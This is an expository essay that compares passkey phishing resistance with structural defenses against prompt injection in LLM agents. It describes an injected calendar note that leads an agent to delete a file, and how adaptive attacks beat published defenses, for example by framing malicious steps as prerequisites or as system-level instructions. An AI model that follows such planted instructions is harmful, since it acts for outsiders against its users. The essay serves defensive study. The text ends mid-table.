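# Phishing-resistant authentication as a model for structural defenses against prompt injection

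## Phishing, prompt injection and the limits of recognising deception

Phishing tricks a person into giving a secret or an approval to an impostor, usually through a fake site or message. Prompt injection is a newer attack on software built around language models, in which an attacker plants text in material the model reads to make the model act for the attacker. Security engineers have worked on phishing for more than twenty years. For logins, they developed the passkey, a credential that produces a valid login only for the site where the user registered it, so it protects the user even when they notice nothing wrong. Prompt injection has no equally settled defense. Several research groups are trying to build structural defenses, meaning software rules that hold even when the model follows the planted text.

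In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) tested a fake website for Bank of the West, an American bank, on volunteers. Its home page was an exact copy of the real one, down to an animated bear, but the "w" of "west" in the address was two v's. A customer who reached such a page through an email about a problem with her account, and then tried to log in, would give her user name and password to whoever ran the site.

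Prompt injection takes a little more explaining. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions such as sending mail or moving money. The model writes a tool call, which is a request for surrounding software to run a function with given arguments (delete a file, say, with the argument "13"). *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. The model writes a tool call, the software runs it, and the result goes into the text that the model reads before writing the next call.

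Suppose a user asks an office agent to move a meeting, and the calendar returns text containing a note planted by an outsider. The note describes a new company policy that whoever reschedules a meeting must log the change by deleting a temporary tracking file, in this case file 13 on the cloud drive. No such policy exists, but the agent moves the meeting and deletes the file. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports this wording, which an automated search produced while attacking a commercial detector. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the text reaches the model through something the agent fetched, whereas in direct injection the hostile text is in the user's own message. Indirect injection is the kind that resembles phishing, because the user is also a victim.

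In both stories every access check worked. The bank's server will accept the stolen password because it is correct, and the cloud drive deleted the file because the agent had permission to delete files. The attackers, who had no authority of their own, used the customer's and the agent's. They could do so because the customer mistook a stranger's page for the bank's, and the model treated a stranger's note as an instruction it should follow.

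### The argument in four premises

With a passkey, the customer no longer has to recognise the bank. The argument for doing something similar with agents depends on four assumptions. Here, "the judge" means whoever has to decide whether a request is genuine, which is the customer in phishing and the model in prompt injection.

1. Nobody can make the judge reliable enough against an attacker who adapts.
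2. Software can establish the source of a request without the judge.
3. Legitimate use seldom needs what the resulting rule forbids.
4. No weaker path remains to which the attacker can steer the victim.

Each of these premises can fail separately. If better training would make people or models reliable enough, there is little reason to put up with rigid rules. If software cannot tell where a request came from, it cannot enforce rules based on origin. The third premise is easy to overlook for logins, because hardly anyone needs to log in to a bank from a site that isn't the bank's. But people use agents precisely so that they will read things and act on what they find. And if a bank accepts passkeys but also takes a code over the phone, an attacker can ask for the code instead.

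The four premises are a reconstruction, and others have argued for structural defenses from a different history. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, place prompt injection in a line of older flaws in which data and commands share a channel. Their closest precedent is SQL injection, where an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's input is added, so the input cannot run as part of the command. Narisetty and colleagues sum up the history as one in which detection failed and structural defenses succeeded.

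They also point out that a parser can tell commands from data in a database language because the language has a grammar, but English has no grammar that makes this possible. Phishing is the more useful precedent here, because a passkey protects the customer at the fake bank even though she still has no reliable way to detect the deception. The comparison is weaker on the third premise, because an agent's work is not one narrow act like a login.

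### How well people spot a fake

Dhamija and colleagues showed 22 university staff and students 19 websites in random order, seven genuine and twelve fake. The participants judged whether each site was genuine, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their reasoning. They had an advantage over real victims because they had been told that some of the sites were fraudulent. They averaged 11.6 correct answers out of 19, compared with the 9.5 expected from random guessing.

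The Bank of the West copy fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Of the other two, one saw the double "v" and one noticed that a date on the page had not been updated. Seventeen people cited the page's content as a reason for their verdict, and some thought the bear video would have been too much work to copy. Six clicked on a security company's seal and reached a genuine page confirming the real bank's certificate, which any site can link to. One of those fooled was a customer of the bank with expert security knowledge who used every indicator the browser offered. Those who were fooled were also more confident in their verdict (4.2 on average) than the two who were not (3.0).

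Participants also mistook genuine pages for fakes. About three quarters rejected a real page from the broker E*Trade, a plain page for mobile users hosted at another company's address. Telling people to be more suspicious can therefore do harm, some of it to honest companies with untidy web addresses.

One participant scored 18 out of 19. He typed each web address by hand in a second window and compared the page that loaded with the one he had been shown. He had done the same in ordinary life since a relative was tricked by a fake PayPal site. His method works, but it is a routine comparison that software can make every time and most people will never make.

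The sample was small, and the participants had nothing of their own to lose. *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) improved on both points. The researchers recruited 67 customers of a single bank. Of these, 28 logged in to their own accounts, and the rest played a role with a test account. Software on the laptop then removed the signs of safety one login at a time. It first removed the "https" and the padlock that mark an encrypted connection. Each customer had also chosen a picture when signing up, which the bank displays above the password box as proof that the site is genuine. The software next replaced this picture with a notice about maintenance (with "maintenance" misspelled). Finally, it showed a full-page browser warning that advised the customer to close the site. The table gives the number who typed their password anyway. The totals shrink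 because the researchers dropped anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm.

| What the customer saw | All participants | Those using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of encryption | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture missing as well | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

Everyone met the clues in the same order, so the results cannot be used to rank the clues, but the groups can be compared. People risking their own money behaved significantly more carefully than the role players did, which is a reason to discount laboratory studies somewhat. Telling some of the role players that their character worried about password theft did not help. Of those 17, 12 went past the warning page, compared with 10 of the 18 who had heard nothing about security. The warning page, which interrupted users, did stop most of the real account holders, but this result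 may overstate how well it works. Schechter and colleagues note that almost nobody had seen the page before, because the browser version it came from had not been released, and that users might learn to click through it.

Training might teach people to recognise phishing, and employers have invested heavily in it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system that sent its staff one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned the 19,789 employees in the study to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or specific to that email. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error message. Many earlier workplace studies had no such group,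 so a fall in clicks could have come from easier emails rather than better-trained staff.

Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, but the choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy drew 30.8%. An attacker who tries a few messages and keeps the most effective one therefore gains far more clicks than the training prevented. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the eighth.

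Part of the explanation is that few users engaged with the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but Ho and colleagues leave open whether these users were simply more conscientious. The mandatory annual course, which staff could not skip in the same way, did no better. How recently someone had taken it was not significantly related to whether they clicked.

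These figures overstate the danger in two ways. Someone who clicks a link has not necessarily given away a password, and the hospital had switched off the mail filters that might have caught the messages. But both limits apply equally to trained and untrained people, so they don't make the training look more effective. For people, the first premise looks about as well supported as a claim of this sort can be. Two decades of padlock icons, security images and training courses improved the results a little, and a patient attacker could undo that improvement.

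### How well models and detectors spot an injection

A language model will not close the training page after ten seconds, but in one respect it is worse placed than the bank's customer, who could have seen the site's true address by reading the address bar closely. Wang and colleagues explain that the developer's instructions, the user's request and any tool results all sit in one memory. Markers separate these parts, but the model processes everything as a single sequence, and hostile text can imitate the trusted parts. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, made the same complaint at a conference, saying that there is no reliable way to enforce a privilege boundary inside that sequence.

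Developers have tried to teach models the boundary anyway, and for a while the results looked excellent. The usual test was to run a fixed list of known injections and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is carried out. Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, took twelve published defenses and let the attacker go second. In their automated attacks a program proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the promising ones and revises them, over and over. In one version another language model suggests the revisions. In another that model also learns from its scores. They ran a public contest with more than 500 human attackers besides. Most of the twelve defenses had originally reported success rates near zero. Most fell to adaptive attacks more than 90% of the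 time. (Two of the twelve mainly address jailbreaks, where the user is the one trying to misuse the model. The pattern was the same there.)

The simplest defenses add wording to the model's instructions. One marks which text to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on task. Attacks from the fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but the adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. A typical successful attack presented the malicious step as a prerequisite for the user's task. Repeating the task does not help in that case, because the model carries out the malicious step as part of the task.

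Training has a different weakness. The developer trains the model to ignore many example injections, and it gets better at ignoring similar text, but the attacker can write other kinds. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained in this way, the standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. Against StruQ, a similar scheme, the automated attacker succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried, mostly by disguising its text as a system-level instruction. They do not rule out training as a defense. In image recognition, it produced real robustness once developers generated fresh attacks inside the training loop, although only against the kind of attack that the loop produced.

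A third approach leaves the model unchanged and puts a separate detector before or after it. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors against adaptive attacks, which got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past PIGuard, the sturdiest, 71% of the time. The note about the tracking file shows why detection is hard. Its wording isn't hostile, and companies do have odd rules about logging changes. It is an attack only because an outsider wrote it, and a detector can't tell that from the wording. A detector strict enough to stop it would also stop a good deal of ordinary office mail, which is the E*Trade problem again. High benchmark scores can hide a detector's weaknesses. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector, Attention Tracker, that scored perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of injections on another set, and missed all of them once the attacker inserted separator tokens.

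MELON, one of the twelve defenses, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the user's request cannot have caused them, so MELON flags an injection. The search bypassed MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defense. Given full knowledge of it, the search soon found texts that told any system doing a summary to disregard the injected instructions, and the success rate rose to 95%. MELON still relies on how the model reacts to text the attacker writes.

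The success rates Nasr and colleagues report are a poor guide to how often ordinary attacks succeed, because the tests favored the attacker. They assumed ample computing power and did not measure the resources each break required. Against the detectors, the search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a criminal would often not have. Human contestants had limited feedback and still beat every defense on the subset used to compare the methods, where the search managed 69%, but their result combines the attempts of hundreds of people. The experiment does show that a near-zero attack success rate against a fixed list is almost no evidence that a defense will withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

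Repeated attempts help attackers against both models and people, but with diminishing returns. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's own figures from adaptive attacks in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues describe this as a failure rate climbing towards certainty, which goes a bit beyond what three data points can show. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate rises much more slowly between ten and a hundred attempts, probably because some situations are easy to attack and others take many attempts. The hospital emails show a similar pattern. Based on the click rates for each message, about two thirds of staff would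 have clicked at least once if everyone were equally gullible, but only 56% did.

Those figures are now out of date. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test by the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Across 19 scenarios, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. After a hundred attempts the rate was still close to zero. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported in the system card (the document of test results) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), citing the same card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. *Claude Fable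 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next system card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, and none of these figures apply to it.

If the 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeed, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. The true figure would be lower because attempts are not independent. If the 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very strong.

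On either reading, the first premise needs rewording for models. The claim that a model will usually give in to a determined attacker described models in 2025 but is now out of date. The new scores also deserve more trust than the near-zero scores that Nasr and colleagues overturned, because at least the coding test used adaptive attacks. A narrower premise still holds. Testers can report how a model did against the attackers they had, but they cannot derive an upper limit on how often attacks will succeed from the way the model works, because nothing in its construction prevents it from following instructions from an untrusted source. As Nasr and colleagues point out, the most an empirical test can do is fail to break a defense.

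### Reducing incidents and bounding them

A low failure rate is worth having even if there is a limit to how low it can go. Suppose a service's agents meet a million hostile documents in a year, each with the success rate of a single attempt in the Gray Swan test. At 18%, 180,000 attacks would succeed; at 0.1%, a thousand would. The case for phishing training is much weaker, because a 1.7-point improvement took the time and attention of nearly twenty thousand people at a hospital. Even after their attacks on detectors, Nasr and colleagues consider them "useful—but limited", because they are easy to install and stop simpler attacks.

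But the thousand is an estimate that depends on an assumption about the attackers. It would be wrong if one of them found a text that works nearly every time and put it in all million documents, and an operator cannot rule that out by measuring. Narisetty and colleagues distinguish between reducing incidents and bounding them. Reducing incidents means that fewer attacks succeed, given attackers like those in the test, while bounding them means identifying some harm that an injection cannot cause, however thoroughly it fools the model. If the office agent has no tool for deleting files and no other tool that could have the same effect, file 13 will remain even if the note about it convinces the model every time.

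The defense an operator needs depends on the harm an attack could do. An operator can accept a small, uncertain failure rate in an agent that summarises news articles, since the worst result is a bad summary. If an agent can empty a bank account, one successful attack may be all the attacker wanted, and nobody can undo it. The newest models have made the failure rate acceptable for many more tasks, but they have also made it more tempting to give agents tasks where a single failure could do irreversible harm.

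Bounds also have drawbacks. The agent without a delete tool cannot delete files for its owner. Asking the owner to approve each deletion restores that ability, but leaves the decision to a person who will tire of reading requests. A bound also covers only the harms its author thought to write down. Fogel, who urges companies to limit what an injected agent can do, described some attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands made the attacker's work easier because the commands the attack needed were already on it.

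## How an origin-bound credential works

A fake bank site, however convincing, can't get anything from a customer's passkey that would let it log in to her account at the real bank. Passwords and one-time codes don't provide this protection, because the customer enters them herself and can be tricked into typing them into the fake site.

### How an attacker relays a code

Suppose a bank asks for a password and then for a six-digit code from an app on the customer's phone. The app and the bank's server share a secret key, and both compute the code from that key and the current time. In a relay attack, an attacker sets up a lookalike site that connects to the real bank in the background. When the customer types her password into the lookalike, the attacker's server enters it at the bank. The bank asks for a code, so the lookalike asks her for one too. She types it, the attacker's server passes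 it on, and the bank logs the attacker in.

One-time codes protect against slower theft, because the bank accepts each code only once and only for a short time. A thief who copies a code and tries it the next day will fail. In a relay, however, the attacker uses the code within seconds, before anyone else has, and the six digits contain no information about the site where the customer typed them.

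The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes login guidelines for federal agencies. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its guideline SP 800-63B-4, defines phishing resistance as the ability of a login protocol to keep secrets and valid login responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. The definition applies however that person reached the fake site, whether by email or through a search engine. Passwords do not meet it. Methods in which a person types in a code by hand don't meet it either, because typing a code does not tie it to the session it was meant for.

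NIST recognises two methods of phishing resistance. Verifier name binding ties the login response cryptographically to the site's authenticated name, so a response made for one name is useless at another. Channel binding ties the response to one particular encrypted connection. A relay involves two connections, one between the customer and the lookalike and one between the lookalike and the bank, so a response tied to the first won't work on the second. The smart cards that US government employees carry use channel binding. Passkeys use name binding, which is slightly weaker because an attacker who obtains a valid certificate for the site's name can impersonate the site.

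### Registering a passkey

Two standards, together called FIDO2, define how passkeys work. WebAuthn covers what a site can ask the browser for and what the browser returns. CTAP covers the messages between the browser and a separate authenticator. An authenticator is the device or software that holds the user's private keys and signs login challenges, such as a phone, a USB security key or a chip inside a laptop. *Web Authentication* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, is the third version of WebAuthn. The first came out in 2019, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, and browsers have had the new passkey features since 2024.

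WebAuthn names a site in two ways. The origin is the scheme, host name and port that identify the site to a browser, for instance "https", "login.example.com" and 443. The relying party identifier is a domain name alone, and it marks out where a credential may work. (The relying party is the site or service that the user logs in to.)

Suppose Bank of the West, whose website was copied in the 2006 study, offers passkeys at bankofthewest.com, and a customer has already logged in by some older method. Registration then goes as follows.

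1. The bank's server generates a challenge, which is a random value of at least 16 bytes. A script on the bank's page hands the browser this challenge and the identifier "bankofthewest.com", and asks for a new credential.
2. The browser compares the identifier with the domain of the page that made the request. The two must be equal, or the identifier must be a parent of the page's domain. If neither holds, the browser normally returns an error and stops.
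3. The browser writes a short record called the client data. It contains the purpose (creating a credential), the challenge and the page's full origin. The browser computes a hash of this record, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sends the hash to the authenticator along with the identifier.
4. The authenticator asks the customer to approve, usually with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. It generates a new pair of keys for this account at this site and stores the private key together with the identifier.
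5. The public key travels back through the browser to the bank's server. The server checks that the challenge, the origin and the identifier are the ones it expected, and saves the public key with the customer's account.

The private key makes signatures. The bank stores only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so a thief who copies the bank's database can't use it to log in.

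The comparison in step 2 is the main defense against phishing. A page at login.bankofthewest.com may use that name or "bankofthewest.com" as its identifier, but not "com", which would let every site ending in .com share the credential. Firefox's automated tests, available on Searchfox, check that a request for "example.com" from that same site succeeds and that one for "com" ends in a security error.

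The script on the page proposes the identifier, but the browser takes the page's address from its own record of where the page came from. Nothing written on the page can change that record, so the copied logo, animated bear and security seal that swayed people in 2006 have no effect on the comparison. The second premise therefore holds for logins: software can establish the source of a request without asking the person to judge it. This is possible because the web already had a system of names that browsers check, but text arriving in an agent's memory has no ready equivalent.

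### Logging in

A login repeats much of this, but it uses the stored key instead of creating one.

1. The bank's server generates a fresh challenge, and the page's script passes it to the browser with the identifier.
2. The browser again compares the identifier with the page's domain.
3. The browser writes new client data, which gives the purpose as a login and includes the new challenge and the page's origin. It sends the hash and the identifier to the authenticator.
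4. The authenticator sets aside every credential whose stored identifier differs from the one it received. If none remain, it returns an error. Otherwise it asks the customer to approve.
5. The authenticator signs a message with the private key, and the browser passes the signature, the authenticator's data and the readable client data to the page, which sends them to the bank.
6. The server checks all of it and either logs the customer in or doesn't.

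The signed message has four parts, joined end to end:

```
hash(identifier) | flags | counter | hash(client data)
```

The hash of the identifier takes 32 bytes, the flags take one, and the counter takes four. Optional extensions can add more. One flag records that somebody was present and touched the device, and another records that a PIN or biometric check succeeded. On authenticators that support it, the counter rises with each login, so a count that fails to rise may alert the server to a cloned device.

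In step 6, the server reads the client data and checks that the purpose is a login, that the challenge is the one it just issued, and that the origin is one of its own. It also checks the hash of the identifier and the flag for the customer's presence. Then it computes its own hash of the client data and uses the stored public key to verify that the signature covers exactly this message.

The name "origin-bound" is slightly imprecise, because the key is bound to a domain and can serve several origins beneath it. Each signature, however, covers only the exact origin that requested it. W3C requires the server to check that origin, even though the browser and the authenticator have already matched the identifier, in case a faulty authenticator signs for the wrong site.

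### The lookalike tries to log in

A phishing site at bankofthevvest.com, spelled with two v's in place of the w, relays everything between the customer and the real bank. She sees the bank's own live page and is certain that she is in the right place. The attacker's server has started a login at the real bank and received a fresh, valid challenge, which the attacker now needs her to sign.

The attacker's obvious attempt is to pass on the bank's request unchanged, with the identifier "bankofthewest.com". The customer's browser compares this identifier with the page's domain, bankofthevvest.com. The identifier neither matches that domain nor is a parent of it, so the browser returns a security error. It never contacts the authenticator, so the customer gets no prompt that she could approve by mistake.

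The attacker can rewrite the request to use the lookalike site's own identifier, "bankofthevvest.com". The browser allows this because any site may use its own credentials, but the authenticator has no credential for that identifier. Including the reference number of the customer's real credential doesn't help, because the authenticator finds that credential and then discards it when the identifiers don't match.

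The attacker might next persuade her to register a new passkey on the lookalike site, perhaps by claiming that the old one has expired. Her authenticator would then have a key for the lookalike site and would sign the bank's live challenge with it. The table compares what the bank's server would receive with what it requires.

| What the server checks | Genuine login | Signed at the lookalike |
|---|---|---|
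| Challenge | The one just issued | The same one, relayed |
| Origin in the client data | bankofthewest.com | bankofthevvest.com |
| Identifier behind the hash | bankofthewest.com | bankofthevvest.com |
| Key that made the signature | The one registered with the bank | One the bank has never seen |

Only the challenge matches what the bank expects. The attacker can edit the client data to give the bank's origin, but this changes the hash, so the signature is no longer valid. To make a new signature, the attacker would need the private key that matches the public key in the bank's records, and that private key has never left the customer's authenticator (or, with some passkeys, the service that copies it between her devices).

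Finally, suppose the attacker has copied a signature from an earlier, genuine login out of a log file. It was made with the right key, for the right origin and identifier, but its challenge is from that earlier login, and the bank has since issued a different one. Swapping in the new challenge breaks the signature, just as editing the origin did.

The browser's comparison has one planned exception. Some companies run one service under several unrelated domains, and a strict rule would lock their customers out. A company can publish a list of other origins that may use its credentials, at a fixed address on the domain that serves as its identifier. If the comparison in step 2 fails, a browser that supports this feature fetches the list before rejecting the request. W3C requires such browsers to handle at least five distinct names, where example.co.uk and example.de count as one, and recommends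 an upper limit to prevent abuse. The lookalike can't exploit this exception because the browser fetches the list from the real bank's domain, and the attacker can't add to it.

This exception bears on the third premise, that legitimate use seldom needs what the rule forbids. A passkey would have failed on the genuine E\*Trade page from the 2006 study because the page was at another company's address. E\*Trade could have fixed this once for all users by listing that address. Even for logins, then, the strict rule needed an exception, and the standard lets the site whose credentials are at stake make one.

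### Similar protections that a relay defeats

Several other security features come with passkeys or resemble them. They protect against other threats, but people easily mistake them for the part that stops phishing.

Public-key signatures alone do not stop phishing. Suppose the device signed any challenge it received, with no identifier or origin. A thief would still find no secrets at the bank, and old signatures would still be useless. But a lookalike site could fetch a live challenge from the bank, pass it to the customer's device and return the signature, and the bank would see a valid login. Asked in a discussion about WebAuthn whether the fresh challenge was enough protection, Ackermann (2022) replied that the challenge helps against interception, but that the origin and the identifier are the defense against phishing. NIST likewise counts cryptographic login as phishing-resistant only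 if it also binds the response to a name or a channel.

Keeping the key in special hardware stops malicious software from copying it, but does not by itself prevent phishing. The devices that banks once gave customers to display one-time codes also kept their secret in hardware, and a customer could still type the code into a fake site. A cloud service can copy a synced passkey to all of a user's devices, yet the passkey still works only for the right domain. NIST does not allow such copyable keys at its highest level of assurance, which requires keys that software cannot extract.

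A fingerprint or face scan helps establish who is holding the device, but not which site is requesting the login. The authenticator checks the scan itself and reports only the result, as a flag in the signed message, so the bank never receives the fingerprint. An app can also require a fingerprint before it displays a one-time code, but NIST still classes that code as vulnerable to phishing, like any other code the user types in.

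Password managers come much closer. A manager stores each password with the site's domain and offers to fill it in only where the domain matches, the same comparison WebAuthn makes, so it would offer nothing on the lookalike site. But the customer can still open the manager, copy the password and paste it in. She may have had to do this before on legitimate sites whose login forms the software couldn't fill, and NIST recommends that sites allow pasting for cases where automatic filling is unavailable. An attacker who gets the password can then use it from anywhere. A passkey prevents this workaround because it gives her nothing to copy. W3C expects the private key to stay hidden even from its owner.

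In push approval, the bank sends a request to an app on the customer's phone and she taps to accept. Attackers learned to trigger request after request until people accepted one to make them stop. Number matching prevents this by displaying a number on the login page that the customer has to type into the app. A customer who isn't logging in has no number to type. NIST now requires customers to enter the number rather than compare two numbers, because people who only had to compare them might approve without looking. Number matching doesn't stop a relay, though, because the lookalike site can show the customer the number that the bank shows the attacker. She then types it into the app and approves the attacker's session.

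Push approval also reverses the direction of the request, because the server contacts the phone directly. Lundberg, an editor of the WebAuthn specification, has argued against this design because an attacker could make a login request appear on the victim's device just by prompting the server, without luring anyone to a fake page. He points to BankID, the Swedish login system, which had this weakness and suffered a great deal of organised fraud. WebAuthn instead requires every login to go through a browser or similar program on the user's own device, because that program compares the names.

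### What has to be trustworthy

The customer no longer has to recognise the bank, but several other things now have to work correctly.

The protection depends first on a trustworthy browser, because the authenticator receives an identifier and a hash and has no access to the address bar. A malicious browser could display any page, ask for the bank's credential and write the bank's origin into the client data, and every later check would pass. FIDO's security analysis assumes that the device and applications are "trustworthy agents of the user", as quoted in *PT-2026-39163* (2026), a security advisory from Positive Technologies.

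The browser must also be the customer's own. People often log in on a computer by scanning a QR code with the phone that holds their passkey. An attacker could open the real bank's site in his own browser, copy the QR code it displays and show it on the lookalike site. If the customer scanned it, the comparison of names would succeed because the attacker's browser is at bankofthewest.com, and the customer's phone would approve a login on his machine. To prevent this, the phone and the computer must exchange data over Bluetooth, which requires them to be near each other. NIST sets the outer limit at 240 metres, the longest range it expects of a Bluetooth connection. The Bluetooth requirement therefore stops an attacker in another country but might not stop one in the next building.

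The authenticator has to keep its private keys secret, match identifiers exactly and wait for approval before it signs. When a user registers, the authenticator can also supply a signed statement of its make and model, which lets an employer accept only devices it has reason to trust.

A programming error can break even an exact comparison of names. GitLab (2026) lists a flaw in a WebAuthn library written in Rust. The library checked whether one name ended with the other but did not require a dot in between, so it would treat hermit-crab.example as part of crab.example, and an attacker's notbankofthewest.com as part of bankofthewest.com. The flaw mattered only on sites that allowed logins from subdomains, an option the library's server side left off by default. Programmers could fix the flaw for everyone by changing a few characters of code, but no such fix exists for customers who misread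 a web address.

The names depend on the domain name system, which directs the browser to a server, and on certificates, which show that the server is entitled to its name. If an attacker redirects the bank's traffic but has no certificate for the bank's domain, the browser detects an error when it sets up the encrypted connection. W3C allows passkeys only on connections made without such errors, so a user who clicks past a certificate warning still cannot use a passkey. This is an improvement on warnings like the one in the 2007 study.

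An attacker can defeat name binding if he also obtains a certificate for bankofthewest.com by tricking or corrupting one of the companies that issue them. Browsers then accept his server as the bank's, so a relay through it works. Channel binding would still stop him because the relay uses two separate connections, which is why NIST considers it more secure. WebAuthn could once use channel binding through a protocol called Token Binding. But the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2, told NIST that most major browser makers had withdrawn their support, and W3C no longer expects anyone to use Token Binding. The designers have in effect accepted the risk of a fraudulent certificate, which is much harder to get than a lookalike domain.

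Every subdomain within the identifier's scope must also be safe. A site at promotions.bankofthewest.com can request a credential for "bankofthewest.com", even if an outside agency runs that site. If users can run their own scripts on a subdomain, those scripts could hijack logins for the parent domain. Lundberg, under the GitHub name emlun (2022), noted this in *Missing specification on rpId validations when calling credentials.get() from a different origin* after a call of the W3C working group. The bank can reduce the danger by choosing a narrower identifier, such as "login.bankofthewest.com", or by having its server accept only an exact list of origins.

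Lastly, the bank's own pages have to be free of hostile code. Helme's *XSS is deadly for passkeys* describes how an attacker who runs a script on the genuine site may be able to register his own passkey on the victim's account. The victim sees nothing, the site records a successful registration, and the attacker can log in whenever he likes. The browser doesn't block the request because it comes from the bank's origin.

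Registration is generally more vulnerable than login. W3C promises that later logins will resist tampering only if registration was secure and the private key has stayed secret. A passkey shows that the person logging in controls the key registered earlier, but the bank has to establish by other means that its customer registered that key.

### What the customer still decides

At every login, the authenticator must prompt the customer for approval, and the server must reject any response that lacks the flag for her presence. This guards against a threat unrelated to fake sites, in which malicious software on her laptop uses a plugged-in security key while she is away. NIST calls the requirement authentication intent and gives the same reason for it. A face scan may not be enough, because a phone's camera can capture a face while its owner is doing something else, so NIST asks for a deliberate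 act such as pressing a button.

The latest version of WebAuthn relaxes registration by letting a browser create a passkey without a prominent prompt if the customer has just logged in to the same site another way and has agreed to this kind of creation.

Less depends on the user's approval with a passkey than with a password. When she types a password, she is both deciding to log in and judging that the site is genuine, and if she is wrong about the site, she gives away her account. With a passkey, she only decides whether to log in. Even if she approves every request without reading it, the signature still goes to a site within the credential's scope.

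Prompts name the site. When a company shares a credential across domains, W3C recommends that the prompt show both names, such as by describing the action as signing in to one site with a passkey for another, because people may otherwise be confused about who is asking. A customer who doesn't read the prompt is still protected from unrelated sites, since only domains on the company's own list can use the credential.

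The customer's approval covers only the login, and the browser does not check what she thinks the login is for. A site can also embed another site's login in its own page if both sites allow it. W3C warns that an attacker could then cover the genuine page with a false one and trick the customer into buying something or transferring money. The passkey would still work correctly, because the bank would receive a valid login from its own customer.

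## What origin binding stopped and how attackers went around it

Large companies used security keys, small USB devices that sign logins much as a passkey does, years before most people had heard of passkeys. Early keys were a second step after a password, which an employee could still give away. Most field evidence about origin binding comes from these keys, much of it from Google.

### Evidence from companies

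*Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's two-year rollout of keys to more than 50,000 employees. In the period examined, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, while none with keys did. Keys were also faster and led to fewer support requests. Google had not assigned employees to the two methods at random, although its system asked both groups for a second step equally often.

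Lang and colleagues give no figure for phishing itself, calling the benefit hard to quantify because it consists of attacks that did not happen. Google also treated codes as equivalent to keys during the study, so an attacker could still have relayed a code from an employee who used codes.

Google made security keys compulsory in early 2017. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported the company's statement that it had seen "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" among its more than 85,000 employees since then. The statement doesn't rule out takeovers that nobody noticed, and the article gives no figure for earlier years for comparison. Still, given how many of the hospital's staff clicked, it is hard to believe that nobody at Google fell for phishing in over a year, so the keys probably protected some accounts.

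Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, reported that at least 76 of its employees received a text message within one minute on 20 July 2022. The message linked to cloudflare-okta.com, a name chosen to resemble Okta, which provides Cloudflare's login service. The attacker had registered the name less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it. The page copied the real login page, immediately relayed whatever people typed to the attacker, and was built to ask for a one-time code as well. Three employees entered their passwords. When the attacker tried them on the real site, Cloudflare's logs showed that the passwords were correct but the logins failed at the security key.

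Twilio, a communications company, disclosed a breach by a very similar attack at around the same time. Comparing the two companies gives only weak evidence that origin binding made the difference, because they may have differed in many other ways and Cloudflare sells several of the products that its account praises. The logs are good evidence for the narrower claim that the attacker couldn't log in even after three people made the mistake the attack depended on.

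When a login looks suspicious, for instance because it comes from a new country, Google asks for further proof. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) used Google's records from early 2018 to measure how often each of several kinds of proof stopped an attack. They studied login attempts that they could attribute to bots, bulk phishers, or attackers targeting particular people. The table gives some of their results, with margins of error in percentage points.

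| Proof requested | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |
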